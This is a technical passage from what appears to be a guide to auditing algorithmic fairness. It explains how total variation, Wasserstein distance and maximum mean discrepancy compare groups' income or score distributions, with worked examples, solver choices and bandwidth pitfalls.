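To guarantee a ratio of at least 0.8, TV has to be at most $a/4$, where $a$ is the minority selection rate. This limit is very strict when few people are selected. It is 0.075 when the minority selection rate is 30%, and 0.01 when the rate is 4%. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants it doesn't intend to hire. That lowers the group's selection rate, so a discriminatory rule barely affects the classifier's error.

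A certificate also covers only one selection rate, which Feldman and colleagues estimate from past decisions in the data. If two groups have a TV of 0.05 and past decisions selected half of the minority, the ratio can't fall below about 0.91 and the dataset passes. But a new rule could select 10% of the minority and 15% of the majority, for a ratio of 0.67.

The more basic difficulty is that the certificate needs an upper bound on TV, and a trained classifier provides only a lower one. Feldman and colleagues assume the auditor has the best possible classifier. In their experiments on three real datasets, none of three standard classifiers showed disparate impact on the data they had certified. This is encouraging, but it tests only three classifiers, and the certificate is supposed to cover every possible rule.

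Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to the definition itself, arguing that failing the four-fifths test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and an employer can still defend a practice as a business necessity. Feldman and colleagues' formula also departs from the regulation, which compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. They always compare with the majority, so their ratio does not flag a disparity when the majority does worse.

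The regulation's future is uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The department reads the law as forbidding only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Civil Rights Act itself still has disparate-impact provisions, and Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that they cover hiring by AI.

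### Near and far values

TV is 0.4 between groups A and B and also between groups A and C, although the average income is 60 thousand in group A, 40 thousand in group B and 52 thousand in group C. TV does not depend on how far apart the incomes are, so it would still be 0.4 if the people in group C who earn 60 thousand instead of 80 thousand got a raise to 79 thousand. An auditor can catch such differences in income by reporting the groups' averages along with the event that attains TV.

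del Barrio and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to repair data, which means changing people's features so that the groups look alike. One common method moves everyone part of the way towards a shared middle distribution. In their example, each group is spread evenly over an interval of length 1. If the intervals start 21 units apart and the repair moves everyone 95% of the way, they end up 1.05 units apart. They still don't overlap, so TV is still 1 and a classifier can still identify everyone's group.

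They propose moving a random 95% of people all the way and leaving the other 5% where they were. The two groups' averages are again 1.05 units apart, but total variation falls to 0.05.

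## Computing the Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance (W1) depends on both how many people differ between two groups and how far apart their values are. Suppose again that the 40% of group C who earn 60 thousand instead of 80 thousand got a raise to 79 thousand. TV between groups A and C would stay at 0.4, but W1 would fall from 8 thousand to 0.4 thousand, because those people would be 1 thousand short instead of 20 thousand.

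### Transport plans

Picture each group's distribution as a pile of earth. A transport plan says how much earth to move from each point of one pile to each point of the other, and W1 is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the share moved from value $x_i$ to value $y_j$, and let $d$ be the ground metric, the chosen distance between two individuals. Then

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\pi\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d(x_i,y_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \pi_{ij}=p_i,\qquad \sum_i \pi_{ij}=q_j .$$

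The constraints are that the plan must use up the first pile exactly and build the second exactly. Because the cost and the constraints are sums of the unknowns with fixed weights, this is a linear program, a standard kind of problem with well-tested solvers. For groups A and B, it has 16 unknowns. One optimal plan is below, with group A's incomes in the rows and group B's in the columns.

| From A (thousands) | To 20 | To 40 | To 60 | To 80 | Share of A |
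|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Share of B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

Five of these entries change someone's income, and each adds 4 thousand to the transport cost (for example, 0.2 of the group moves from 40 to 20 thousand), for a total of 20 thousand. Spreading each income level of group A over group B's incomes in proportion to B's shares would give a total of 28.4 thousand.

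Another plan also moves people by 20 thousand on average. It leaves in place the 60% of the group that the two distributions share, moves 30% from 80 to 20 and moves 10% from 60 to 40. Both plans give the same W1 but pair different people, which matters to an auditor who wants to use a plan to compare individuals.

W2, which uses squared distances, breaks the tie. The plan in the table gives 23.7 thousand and the other would give 33.5 thousand, because squaring gives long moves more weight. With a single feature, W2 has exactly one optimal plan, so it suits an audit that needs a definite matching. It also suits an auditor who thinks one large disadvantage is worse than many small ones. For two normal distributions, W2 has a simple formula: the square root of the sum of the squared difference in means and the squared difference in standard deviations. In Filippi and colleagues' example, where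 both groups' scores centre on 50 with standard deviations of 2 and 18, W2 is 16 points and W1 is about 12.8.

### One feature

Computing the Wasserstein distance for a single numerical feature or score doesn't require a linear program. The *Course notes on Computational Optimal Transport* explain why. Suppose a plan moves one person from 40 to 80 and another from 60 to 20. These moves cross, and their distances total 80. If the first person goes to 20 and the second to 80, the total is only 40. Uncrossing two moves never increases the total, so some plan with the smallest total keeps everyone in order.

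For two samples of equal size, the auditor can therefore sort both, pair the lowest value with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest and so on, and average the differences. If the sizes differ, the same idea works with shares. Let $F_a(t)$ be the share of group $a$ with a value of at most $t$. Then

$$W_1=\int \big|F_a(t)-F_b(t)\big|\,dt .$$

This is the area between the two cumulative curves. It extends the earlier formula for scores, which used the share above $t$, to values on any scale. In the running example the curves are flat between the four possible incomes, so the area consists of three rectangles, each 20 thousand wide.

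| Income range (thousands) | A at or below | B at or below | C at or below | Area, A and B | Area, A and C | Area, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 60 to 80 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| W1 | | | | 20 | 8 | 16 |

TV is 0.4 both between A and B and between A and C. In each case, 40% of people would need a different income for the groups to match, but their incomes would change by 50 thousand on average for A and B and by only 20 thousand for A and C. Groups B and C are the furthest apart by TV, but groups A and B are the furthest apart by W1.

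### Units and thresholds

W1 is in the units of the ground metric, so an auditor can change the number by changing how the data record income.

| How the data record income | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands a year | 20 | 8 |
| Thousands a month | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Millions a year | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Position between the lowest and highest income, from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Natural logarithm | 0.46 | 0.12 |

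A rule such as "W1 below 0.1 is acceptable" would pass both pairs if the data record income in millions and fail both in every other row. In each of the first four rows, though, A and B are 2.5 times as far apart as A and C. With logarithms, which measure differences as ratios, they are about 4 times as far apart. Using logarithms makes sense if the step from 20 to 40 thousand matters more to people than the step from 60 to 80 thousand.

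One solution is to divide the distance by a reference scale. Miroshnikov and colleagues, in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, suggest using the largest possible value if a model's output has a limit, and twice the standard deviation if it doesn't. If the incomes in the example were a model's predictions, groups A and B would be 0.25 apart on the first scale and 0.45 on the second, with the groups weighted equally. Dividing by the observed range is also fragile. One applicant with an income of 1.22 million would widen the range from 60 thousand to 1.2 million and, in a large sample, cut the scaled distance between A and B from 0.33 to about 0.017.

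Even when scores lie between 0 and 1, so that W1 can't exceed 1, a threshold for W1 doesn't carry over from one model to another. Suppose a model predicts a rare event, such as a default, and gives everyone in one group a risk of 0.02 and everyone in the other a risk of 0.04. W1 is 0.02, well under Mougan and colleagues' limit of 0.05, but a lender who refuses anyone above 0.03 would refuse everyone in the second group and nobody in the first.

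The scale of the scores also affects W1 when only their ranking matters. Suppose the lender squares the scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The applicants stay in the same order, and the lender can make all the same decisions by adjusting the cut-off. But W1 rises from 0.13 to 0.22 for A and C, and falls from 0.27 to 0.22 for B and C. TV doesn't change. Miroshnikov and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage, since a measure of income inequality should change when incomes spread out. That seems right for money and for probabilities that a bank uses to set interest rates. For a score used only to rank people, it is better to replace each score with its percentile in the whole population before computing W1.

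### Extreme values

W1 has no upper limit when the feature has none, so a few people can dominate it. If two groups of 1,000 people are identical except that one person in the first earns 8 million instead of 80 thousand, W1 is 7.9 thousand. This is almost the same as W1 between A and C, where 40% of the people earn 20 thousand less. TV is 0.001, and W2 is 250 thousand because it squares the gap.

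An auditor can see this in the transport plan, because one entry accounts for the entire distance. The best remedy is usually to cap incomes at a level above which they can't affect any decision, since a lender doesn't treat 8 million differently from 1 million. Taking logarithms also helps. The single high earner then adds less than 0.005, compared with 0.12 for the difference between A and C. The report should state which remedy the auditor used, because it changes the distance as much as a change of unit does.

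### Several features

With more than one feature, the ground metric has to combine differences in unlike things. A common form is a weighted sum,

$$d(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,|x_k-y_k| ,$$

and the weights decide who counts as similar. Compare someone who earns 60 thousand and has 5 years' work experience with two others. One earns 50 thousand with the same experience, and the other earns 60 thousand with 10 years' experience. If the data record income in thousands and the weights are 1, the distances are 10 and 5. If the data record income in single units of currency, they are 10,000 and 5, and experience hardly matters.

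Most analysts remove the effect of units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation. If that is 20 thousand for income and 4 years for experience, a difference of 10 thousand in income becomes 0.5 and a difference of 5 years in experience becomes 1.25. But a typical difference in shoe size then counts as much as a typical difference in income. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues leave the distance between people for the auditor to choose. The data can't determine this choice, because it depends on which differences ought to matter for the decision. Someone who knows the domain should set the weights, and the auditor should repeat the calculation with other plausible weights to see whether the conclusion holds.

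Categories such as type of housing have no natural distances between them. The simplest choice is a distance of 1 between any two different categories and 0 within the same one. W1 on that feature alone then equals TV. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would be a mistake because it arbitrarily makes the third twice as far from the first as the second is. The steps between ordered categories, such as levels of education, do have meaning, but the auditor must still choose how large each step is. When categories and numbers appear together, the auditor must also decide what difference in income counts as much as one change of housing type.

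Correlated features cause double counting. Suppose a dataset contains income, rent and credit limit, and the last two are fixed multiples of income. After each feature is divided by its standard deviation, the distance is three times what it would be for income alone, although the extra columns add no information. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the correlations, but it also magnifies differences that run against them. If income and rent have a correlation of 0.9, two people who differ by one standard deviation in both are 1.0 apart when the differences are in the same direction and 4.5 apart when they are in opposite directions. An auditor may not want a person with a higher income and a cheap flat to count as so unusual, and dropping near-duplicate features is often simpler.

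Computing W1 separately for each feature is simpler, but it misses differences in how the features combine. For example, high earners might have long experience in one group and short experience in the other. Income and experience can still each have the same distribution in both groups, in which case both separate distances are zero.

### Exact and approximate solvers

Sorting doesn't work with several features, so a computer has to solve the linear program, which has 100 million unknowns for two groups of 10,000 people. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) reports that the classic exact algorithms take roughly $n^3$ steps for $n$ people per group, so doubling both groups makes them take about eight times as long. Sorting takes about $n\log n$ steps, so comparing groups on a single score is quick even for millions of people.

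Many exact solvers use the network simplex algorithm. As *A Survey on Algorithmic Developments in Optimal Transport Problem with Applications* (2025) explains, the algorithm starts with a valid plan and repeatedly shifts earth around a closed loop of routes, lowering the total cost while still matching both piles. It stops when no loop would lower the cost further. According to the *User guide* for the Python library POT, `ot.emd` returns the plan and `ot.emd2` returns the distance.

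For larger samples, most people use an approximation that adds a penalty to the cost:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d(x_i,y_j)-\varepsilon H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\pi_{ij}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the plan, which is larger when the plan spreads earth over more routes. The best plan then has the form $\pi_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-d(x_i,y_j)/\varepsilon}\,v_j$. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors $u$ and $v$ by scaling the rows to match the first group, then the columns to match the second, and repeating until the factors stop changing. Each round only requires multiplying a table by a list of numbers, which graphics processors do very fast.

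The result depends on $\varepsilon$, which is in the same units as the ground metric. In the running example, with $\varepsilon$ at 20 thousand, the plan between groups A and B has a transport cost of 21.6 thousand instead of 20 thousand. The plan between group A and an identical copy of itself has a transport cost of 9.8 thousand instead of zero, which is more than the true distance between A and C. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 thousand, both figures are right to several decimal places. A common correction subtracts half of each group's transport cost to itself. This gives zero for identical groups but reduces the 21.6 thousand to 11.8 thousand, so an auditor can't compare corrected figures with exact ones.

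With a small $\varepsilon$, the algorithm is slower and can fail. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains that it often never finishes once some of the factors $e^{-d/\varepsilon}$ are so small that the computer stores them as zero. In the example, this happens for the longest move, 60 thousand, when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 thousand. Calculating with logarithms avoids the problem. *Improved Complexity Analysis of the Sinkhorn and Greenkhorn Algorithms for Optimal Transport* (2023) proves a running-time bound proportional to $n^2\log n$ times the squared ratio of the largest ground distance to the accepted error. Halving the accepted error quadruples the bound. One extreme income raises the largest distance, so it increases this bound as well as distorting W1.

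An auditor with a few thousand people per group should use an exact solver, which avoids these choices. With many features, sampling error is often a bigger problem than computing time, because the estimate converges slowly to the true distance.

### Matching people across groups

The transport plan contains more information than the distance, because it pairs members of one group with members of the other. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses these pairs to audit a model. For example, it matches each woman with a similar man and compares the model's decisions for the two. The women the model hires while rejecting their male counterparts form the positive flipset, and the women it rejects while hiring their counterparts form the negative flipset.

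In the running example, the lender approves incomes of 60 thousand or more. 40% of group A is approved while their matched counterparts in group B are refused, and no pair goes the other way. The two flipsets are the sets of pairs whose decisions differ in each direction. If the matching is exact, the difference in their sizes equals the gap in approval rates, so statistical parity holds exactly when they are the same size. If both are large, the model may be treating subgroups differently even when the overall approval rates are equal.

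Black and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated job applicants with two features, work experience and hair length. A model trained to equalise hiring rates hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. Of 10,000 women, 1,215 were hired when their counterparts weren't, and 715 were rejected when their counterparts were hired. The women who gained had hair 1.6 standard deviations longer than their counterparts' and slightly less experience. Those who lost had 1.3 standard deviations less experience than theirs. The model used long hair as a proxy for being a woman, which disadvantaged short-haired people of both sexes.

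The matching was also imperfect. The flipsets differ by 500 women, or 5 percentage points, but the gap in hiring rates is only about 3 points, and the rest is matching error. Black and colleagues did not use an exact plan because they found it unstable. When they held one person fixed and redrew the other 499 in each sample, that person's counterpart changed drastically. So they trained a neural network to move people from one group to the other, with a penalty on the distance moved and a second network trained to distinguish moved people from real ones. In a check on two identical distributions with 10,000 people each, where a perfect method would find almost no flips, theirs found 315, or about 3%. An auditor should therefore give little weight to flipsets of that size.

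The signal can be much stronger on real data. Black and colleagues used records from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city created to predict who would be involved in violent crime, and deliberately built a classifier that relied on drug arrests. It marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. In only 4 pairs, the white person was marked as high risk and the Black person as low risk. To find the cause, they listed the features that differed most, and most consistently, between the people in a flipset and their counterparts, and drug arrests ranked first.

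Because of how the matching works, a flip is still not proof of discrimination. In another simulation by Black and colleagues, the only feature was the number of past arrests, which was higher in one group. The method pairs people by their rank within their own group, so it matched members of that group with people who had fewer arrests. It found 2,572 flips in one direction and none in the other. FairTest, an older method that compares people with similar numbers of arrests, found a disparity between the groups as a whole, but a smaller one in every subgroup it examined. Which comparison is right depends on whether arrests are a fair measure of risk or reflect heavier policing of one group. Black and colleagues accept this, and treat flipsets as a starting point for investigation.

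Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues instead pair people by their outcomes and then measure how different the paired people are in their features. If someone shares an outcome only with people very unlike them, the policy may be judging the groups by different standards. They add up these differences to get a figure for each group, though an average would be easier to compare between groups of different sizes.

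### Direction and features

W1 is the same in both directions, so a distance of 20 thousand between groups A and B doesn't show which group is richer. Miroshnikov and colleagues recover the direction by splitting the area between the cumulative curves into two parts, one for the cut-offs at which the model favours the unprotected group and one for those at which it favours the protected group. The two parts add up to W1, and their difference is the gap between the two groups' averages.

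All 20 thousand of the difference between groups A and B is in A's favor. Between groups B and C, C is ahead by 14 thousand over the ranges from 20 to 60 thousand, and B is ahead by 2 thousand from 60 to 80 thousand, because only B has anyone earning 80 thousand. W1 is the sum of these two amounts, 16 thousand, and the gap in averages is the difference between them, 12 thousand.

The same method can show which features a difference comes from. For each feature, Miroshnikov and colleagues compute its contribution to every person's score, then take W1 between the two groups' contributions. They tested this on a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. W1 between men's and women's scores was 0.19, almost all of it in men's favour. Marital status contributed about 0.12, far more than any other feature. Removing it and retraining the model reduced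 the distance to about 0.10, but also lowered the AUC on new data from 0.918 to 0.855.

The features' contributions don't add up to the model's distance, because contributions that favour different groups can cancel. In a simulated model with five features, the contributions totalled 0.32, but the distance between the groups' scores was 0.15. Miroshnikov and colleagues also give a version based on Shapley values that does add up. It requires a calculation for every combination of features, so with 100 features they suggest sorting them into about 10 sets of related features, which leaves 1,024 combinations.

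### The metric in AIF360

Auditors could easily misread the `ot_distance` function in AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit. It compares the true labels with the model's predictions within each group, not one group with another. A lender's model that predicted every repayment correctly would get a distance of 0 for every group, even if it approved 70% of one group and 30% of another. The function therefore measures a kind of prediction error, which may be worth comparing across groups but has no direct link to statistical parity.

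The function accepts yes-or-no, unordered, ordered and continuous outcomes, one variable at a time, and users can supply their own table of ground distances. If they don't, it rescales the labels and the predictions so that each list adds up to 1, and uses the differences between the rescaled values as distances. Each person's value therefore shrinks as the list grows, and so do the distances. For example, the function puts two unrelated lists of 1,000 random numbers only 0.00002 apart.

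For a model that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data on US defendants, the function returns 0.0002 for men and 0.0016 for women. The data include far more men than women, so some of that eightfold gap probably reflects group size rather than prediction quality. To measure the distance between two groups' scores, an auditor should sort the scores and apply the one-feature formula directly, which takes a few lines of code.

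## Computing maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) behaves like the Wasserstein distance (W1) when values are close together and like total variation (TV) when they are far apart. The auditor chooses the scale at which it shifts from one behavior to the other.

### Average similarity

The most common choice of kernel, the function that scores how alike two people are, is the Gaussian kernel,

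$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $r$ is the distance between the two people and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. Two people with the same income have a similarity of 1. With a bandwidth of 20 thousand, the similarity is 0.61 if their incomes differ by 20 thousand, 0.14 if they differ by 40 thousand and 0.01 if they differ by 60 thousand.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, write the square of MMD as

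$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two people drawn at random from one group, and $y$ and $y'$ are two from the other. This is the average similarity within each group, added together, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. If the groups have the same distribution, people are on average as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the result is zero.

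| Groups | Within the first | Within the second | Between them | MMD² | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.452 | 0.242 | 0.49 |
| A and C | 0.573 | 0.753 | 0.600 | 0.126 | 0.35 |
| B and C | 0.573 | 0.753 | 0.544 | 0.238 | 0.49 |

Geometrically, a kernel places each person at a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar people are close together. MMD is the distance between the two groups' average points. This distance equals the largest gap between the groups' averages of any test function with norm at most 1, because the function with the largest gap points from one average point to the other.

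Suppose again that the 40% of group C who earn 60 thousand instead of 80 thousand got a raise to 79 thousand. MMD between groups A and C would fall from 0.35 to 0.02. If their counterparts in group A instead earned 100 thousand or a million more than these people, MMD would be 0.57 in both cases, because the similarity between incomes that far apart is already practically zero. Extreme values therefore have little effect on MMD. The one person in a thousand who earns 8 million instead of 80 thousand raised W1 to 7.9 thousand, but gives an MMD of only 0.001.

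### Estimates from samples

With samples of $m$ and $n$ people, the obvious estimate replaces each average in the formula with an average over all pairs in the data. These include each person paired with themselves, which always gives a similarity of 1 and makes the within-group averages, and therefore the estimate, too high. For two samples of 100 people, both drawn from group A, this method gives an average squared MMD of 0.0085, which corresponds to an MMD of 0.09, although the true value is zero.

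The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-pairs:

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The unbiased estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy can be negative. Suppose an auditor samples two people from each group, and in both samples one earns 20 thousand and the other 60 thousand. The similarity between the two people in each sample is 0.14. Across the samples, half of the pairs have identical incomes and a similarity of 1, so the average similarity is 0.57. The unbiased estimate is 0.14 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.57 = −0.86, while the biased estimate for the same data is 0. The unbiased estimate must sometimes fall below zero when the true value is zero, because it has to be right on average.

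The unbiased estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy can be negative, so an auditor who uses it should report the squared value instead of taking the square root. Replacing negative estimates with zero would bring back an upward bias, which matters when an audit averages over many pairs of groups. A permutation test can show whether a positive estimate is larger than chance would produce.

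Both estimates compare everyone with everyone else, which means about 200 million pairs for two groups of 10,000 people. Gretton and colleagues give a faster version that uses each person in only a few pairs, but its result is noisier. *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) instead compares everyone with a small set of "landmark" people. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, an auditor needs neither method. A table of the 10,201 similarities between the 101 possible scores, weighted by the share of each group with each score, gives the biased estimate exactly for any number of people.

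### Characteristic kernels

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are both characteristic. The Laplace kernel uses the distance between points where the Gaussian uses the squared distance. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, give this property as the condition for MMD to be a true distance between distributions.

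Simpler kernels can miss real differences. The kernel $(1+xy)^2$, for example, compares only the average and the spread. Consider a group in which 15% earn 20 thousand, 5% earn 40 thousand, 45% earn 60 thousand and 35% earn 80 thousand. It has the same average income and standard deviation as group A, so this kernel gives an MMD of zero. But the lender who approves everyone earning at least 60 thousand would approve 80% of this group and 70% of group A. The Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 20 thousand detects the difference, though its MMD is only 0.09.

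### Choosing the bandwidth

A characteristic kernel guarantees that MMD is above zero when the groups' distributions differ, but MMD may still be too small to notice. Its size depends heavily on the kernel's bandwidth.

| Bandwidth (thousands) | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
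| 200 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With a very wide bandwidth, everyone counts as nearly alike, and MMD shrinks towards the gap in average incomes divided by the bandwidth. Groups A and B have average incomes 20 thousand apart, so at a bandwidth of 200 thousand their MMD is about 0.10. An auditor who chose this bandwidth would in effect be comparing averages. With a very narrow bandwidth, two people count as alike only if they have the same income, so MMD depends on the differences in the shares of people at each income and not on how far apart the incomes are. The bandwidth also changes how the pairs rank, with groups A and B the closest pair at 2 thousand and the furthest apart at 200 thousand.

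A narrow bandwidth is a bigger problem when incomes take many values. *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* (Schrab, 2025) shows that as the bandwidth shrinks, the true MMD goes to zero and the biased estimate of its square goes to $1/m+1/n$, whatever the two groups look like. With 500 people in each group, an auditor would then estimate an MMD of about 0.06 whether the groups were identical or had nothing in common.

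The usual compromise is the median rule, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of people in the combined sample. In the running example this is 20 thousand for every pair of groups. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, divide the median by $\sqrt2$ but note that some authors don't. Dividing raises MMD between groups A and C from 0.35 to 0.45. An auditor gets the same increase by putting 20 thousand into Schrab's version of the Gaussian kernel, which has $\sigma^2$ where the formula above has $2\sigma^2$.

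Garreau and colleagues used pairs of bell curves to compare the median rule with choosing the bandwidth that gives a test the best chance of detecting a difference. The two methods gave similar bandwidths when the curves had different averages, but the median rule gave one that was too wide when only the spread differed. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) states more generally that the rule fails when the differences between groups occur at a different scale from the data's overall spread.

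Such differences could easily matter in an audit. Suppose a hiring tool's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 for 80% of each group. The other 20% score 51 in one group and 49 in the other, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 50. The interview rates then differ by 20 percentage points. The median rule gives a bandwidth of about 26 points, which is so wide that 49 and 51 are nearly indistinguishable, and MMD is 0.015. W1 is also small, at 0.4 points. With a bandwidth of 1 point, MMD is 0.26.

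The median rule can also do badly with many features. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives a formula for the squared MMD between groups whose features have different averages, using a Laplace kernel. With 100 features, the formula implies that the median rule gives a squared MMD about 500 times smaller than a bandwidth ten times as wide.

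A poorly chosen bandwidth mainly makes a test miss real differences. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) reports results for six bandwidths, each run 500 times. The narrowest and widest bandwidths detected real differences noticeably less often, and the median rule did about as well as the best fixed choice. All six raised false alarms at about the intended rate of 5%.

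Using several bandwidths reduces the risk of choosing a bad one. *A Unified View of Optimal Kernel Hypothesis Testing* (Schrab, 2025) covers two ways to do this: pooling, which merges the kernels, and aggregation, which merges the results of separate tests. Averaging the kernels is a simple form of pooling, and the resulting squared MMD is the average of the kernels' separate squared MMDs. Averaging kernels with bandwidths of 10, 20 and 40 thousand gives an MMD of 0.45 between groups A and B, 0.38 between A and C, and 0.47 between B and C.

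An auditor can also learn the kernel from data, for instance with a neural network. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) explains that this requires choosing the kernel on one part of the sample and computing MMD on the other, which leaves less data for the estimate. Without the split, the kernel would fit chance differences in the sample and exaggerate the distance. Learned kernels suit an auditor who only wants to know whether two groups differ, but they are a poor way to track a disparity over time because each audit would use a different measure.

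### Comparing values

An MMD of 0.49 has no unit, whereas TV is a share of people and W1 is an amount of income. With a Gaussian kernel the largest possible value is about 1.41, and with other kernels there may be no limit. A rule such as "MMD below 0.15 is acceptable" would pass groups A and B at a bandwidth of 200 thousand and fail them at 20 thousand. Even the median rule doesn't make audits comparable, since the bandwidth it sets changes with the spread of the data. An auditor who compares several pairs of groups, or several years, should use one kernel and one bandwidth throughout and state both in the report.

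Some analysts relate scores to group membership with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence between two variables. Schrab shows that when the second variable is a group label, and its kernel is 1 for identical labels and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals the squared MMD multiplied by $2w^2(1-w)^2$, where $w$ is one group's share of the data. For groups A and B, this gives 0.030 if they are equally large, but 0.004 if one makes up only 10% of applicants. MMD is the better figure to report because HSIC can be tiny just because one group is small.

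### The witness function

The test function that produces the largest gap is called the witness function. An auditor can use it to see where two groups differ. Up to a scaling factor, its value at an income $t$ is the average similarity of the first group's members to someone earning $t$, minus the same average for the second group:

$$f(t)\;\propto\;\mathbb E[k(x,t)]-\mathbb E[k(y,t)].$$

The witness function is positive where the first group is more common and negative where the second is. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, both with the same average and variance. The witness function is negative at the centre and in both tails, where the Laplace distribution has more people, and positive in between. If two groups' model scores had these shapes, a very high cut-off would select a larger share of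 the Laplace group, even though the groups' averages are equal.

For the running example, with a bandwidth of 20 thousand, the unscaled values are:

| Yearly income (thousands) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −0.34 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| A minus C | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| B minus C | 0.29 | −0.01 | −0.34 | −0.19 |

The first row shows correctly that group B is more common at low incomes and group A at high ones. The second row is misleading because its most negative value is at 40 thousand, which equal shares of groups A and C earn. The value is so low there because many people in group C earn 60 thousand. The third row is negative at 80 thousand, even though 10% of group B and nobody in group C earns that much. The witness function blurs differences over roughly one bandwidth, so an auditor should check it against the groups' actual shares or redraw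 it with a narrower bandwidth.

### MMD as a training penalty

Developers also use MMD to reduce disparities, by adding a penalty during training that grows as two groups' scores move apart. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's version, MinDiff, which was designed for systems that flag something undesirable, such as an abusive comment. The penalty compares the groups' scores only among examples that should not be flagged. If those scores have the same distribution in both groups, the false-positive rates are equal at every cut-off. This goal differs from statistical parity because the groups can still be flagged at different overall rates.

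An earlier version penalised the correlation between scores and group membership, which is zero whenever the two groups' average scores are equal. Prost and colleagues compared the two penalties on US census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. With no penalty, accuracy was 84.5% and the false-positive rates of men and women differed by 0.12. The MMD penalty brought the gap below 0.01 while keeping accuracy above 83%, but the correlation penalty could not get it below 0.02. Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave similar results. The best bandwidths were between about 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the scores.

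They also tried MinDiff on two unnamed production systems. In a classifier, the protected group's false-positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, which is a large improvement but still leaves a large gap. In a recommender system, the correlation penalty cut a gap in ranking accuracy by 60% and MMD by 65%. Neither system lost overall performance.

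MinDiff is part of the Model Remediation library for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. TensorFlow's overview page warns that the penalty can reduce performance on the original task, and leaves that trade-off to the product owner. Google last updated the page in May 2022, which suggests it no longer actively develops the method.

In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener and colleagues use a different kernel, based on plain distance, that has no bandwidth. This makes the penalty proportional to the energy distance, which for a single score or feature is twice the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative curves. The energy distance is 13.6 thousand for groups A and B, 6.4 thousand for A and C, and 10.4 thousand for B and C, the same order as W1. Squaring makes large gaps at a few cut-offs count for more than small gaps at many.

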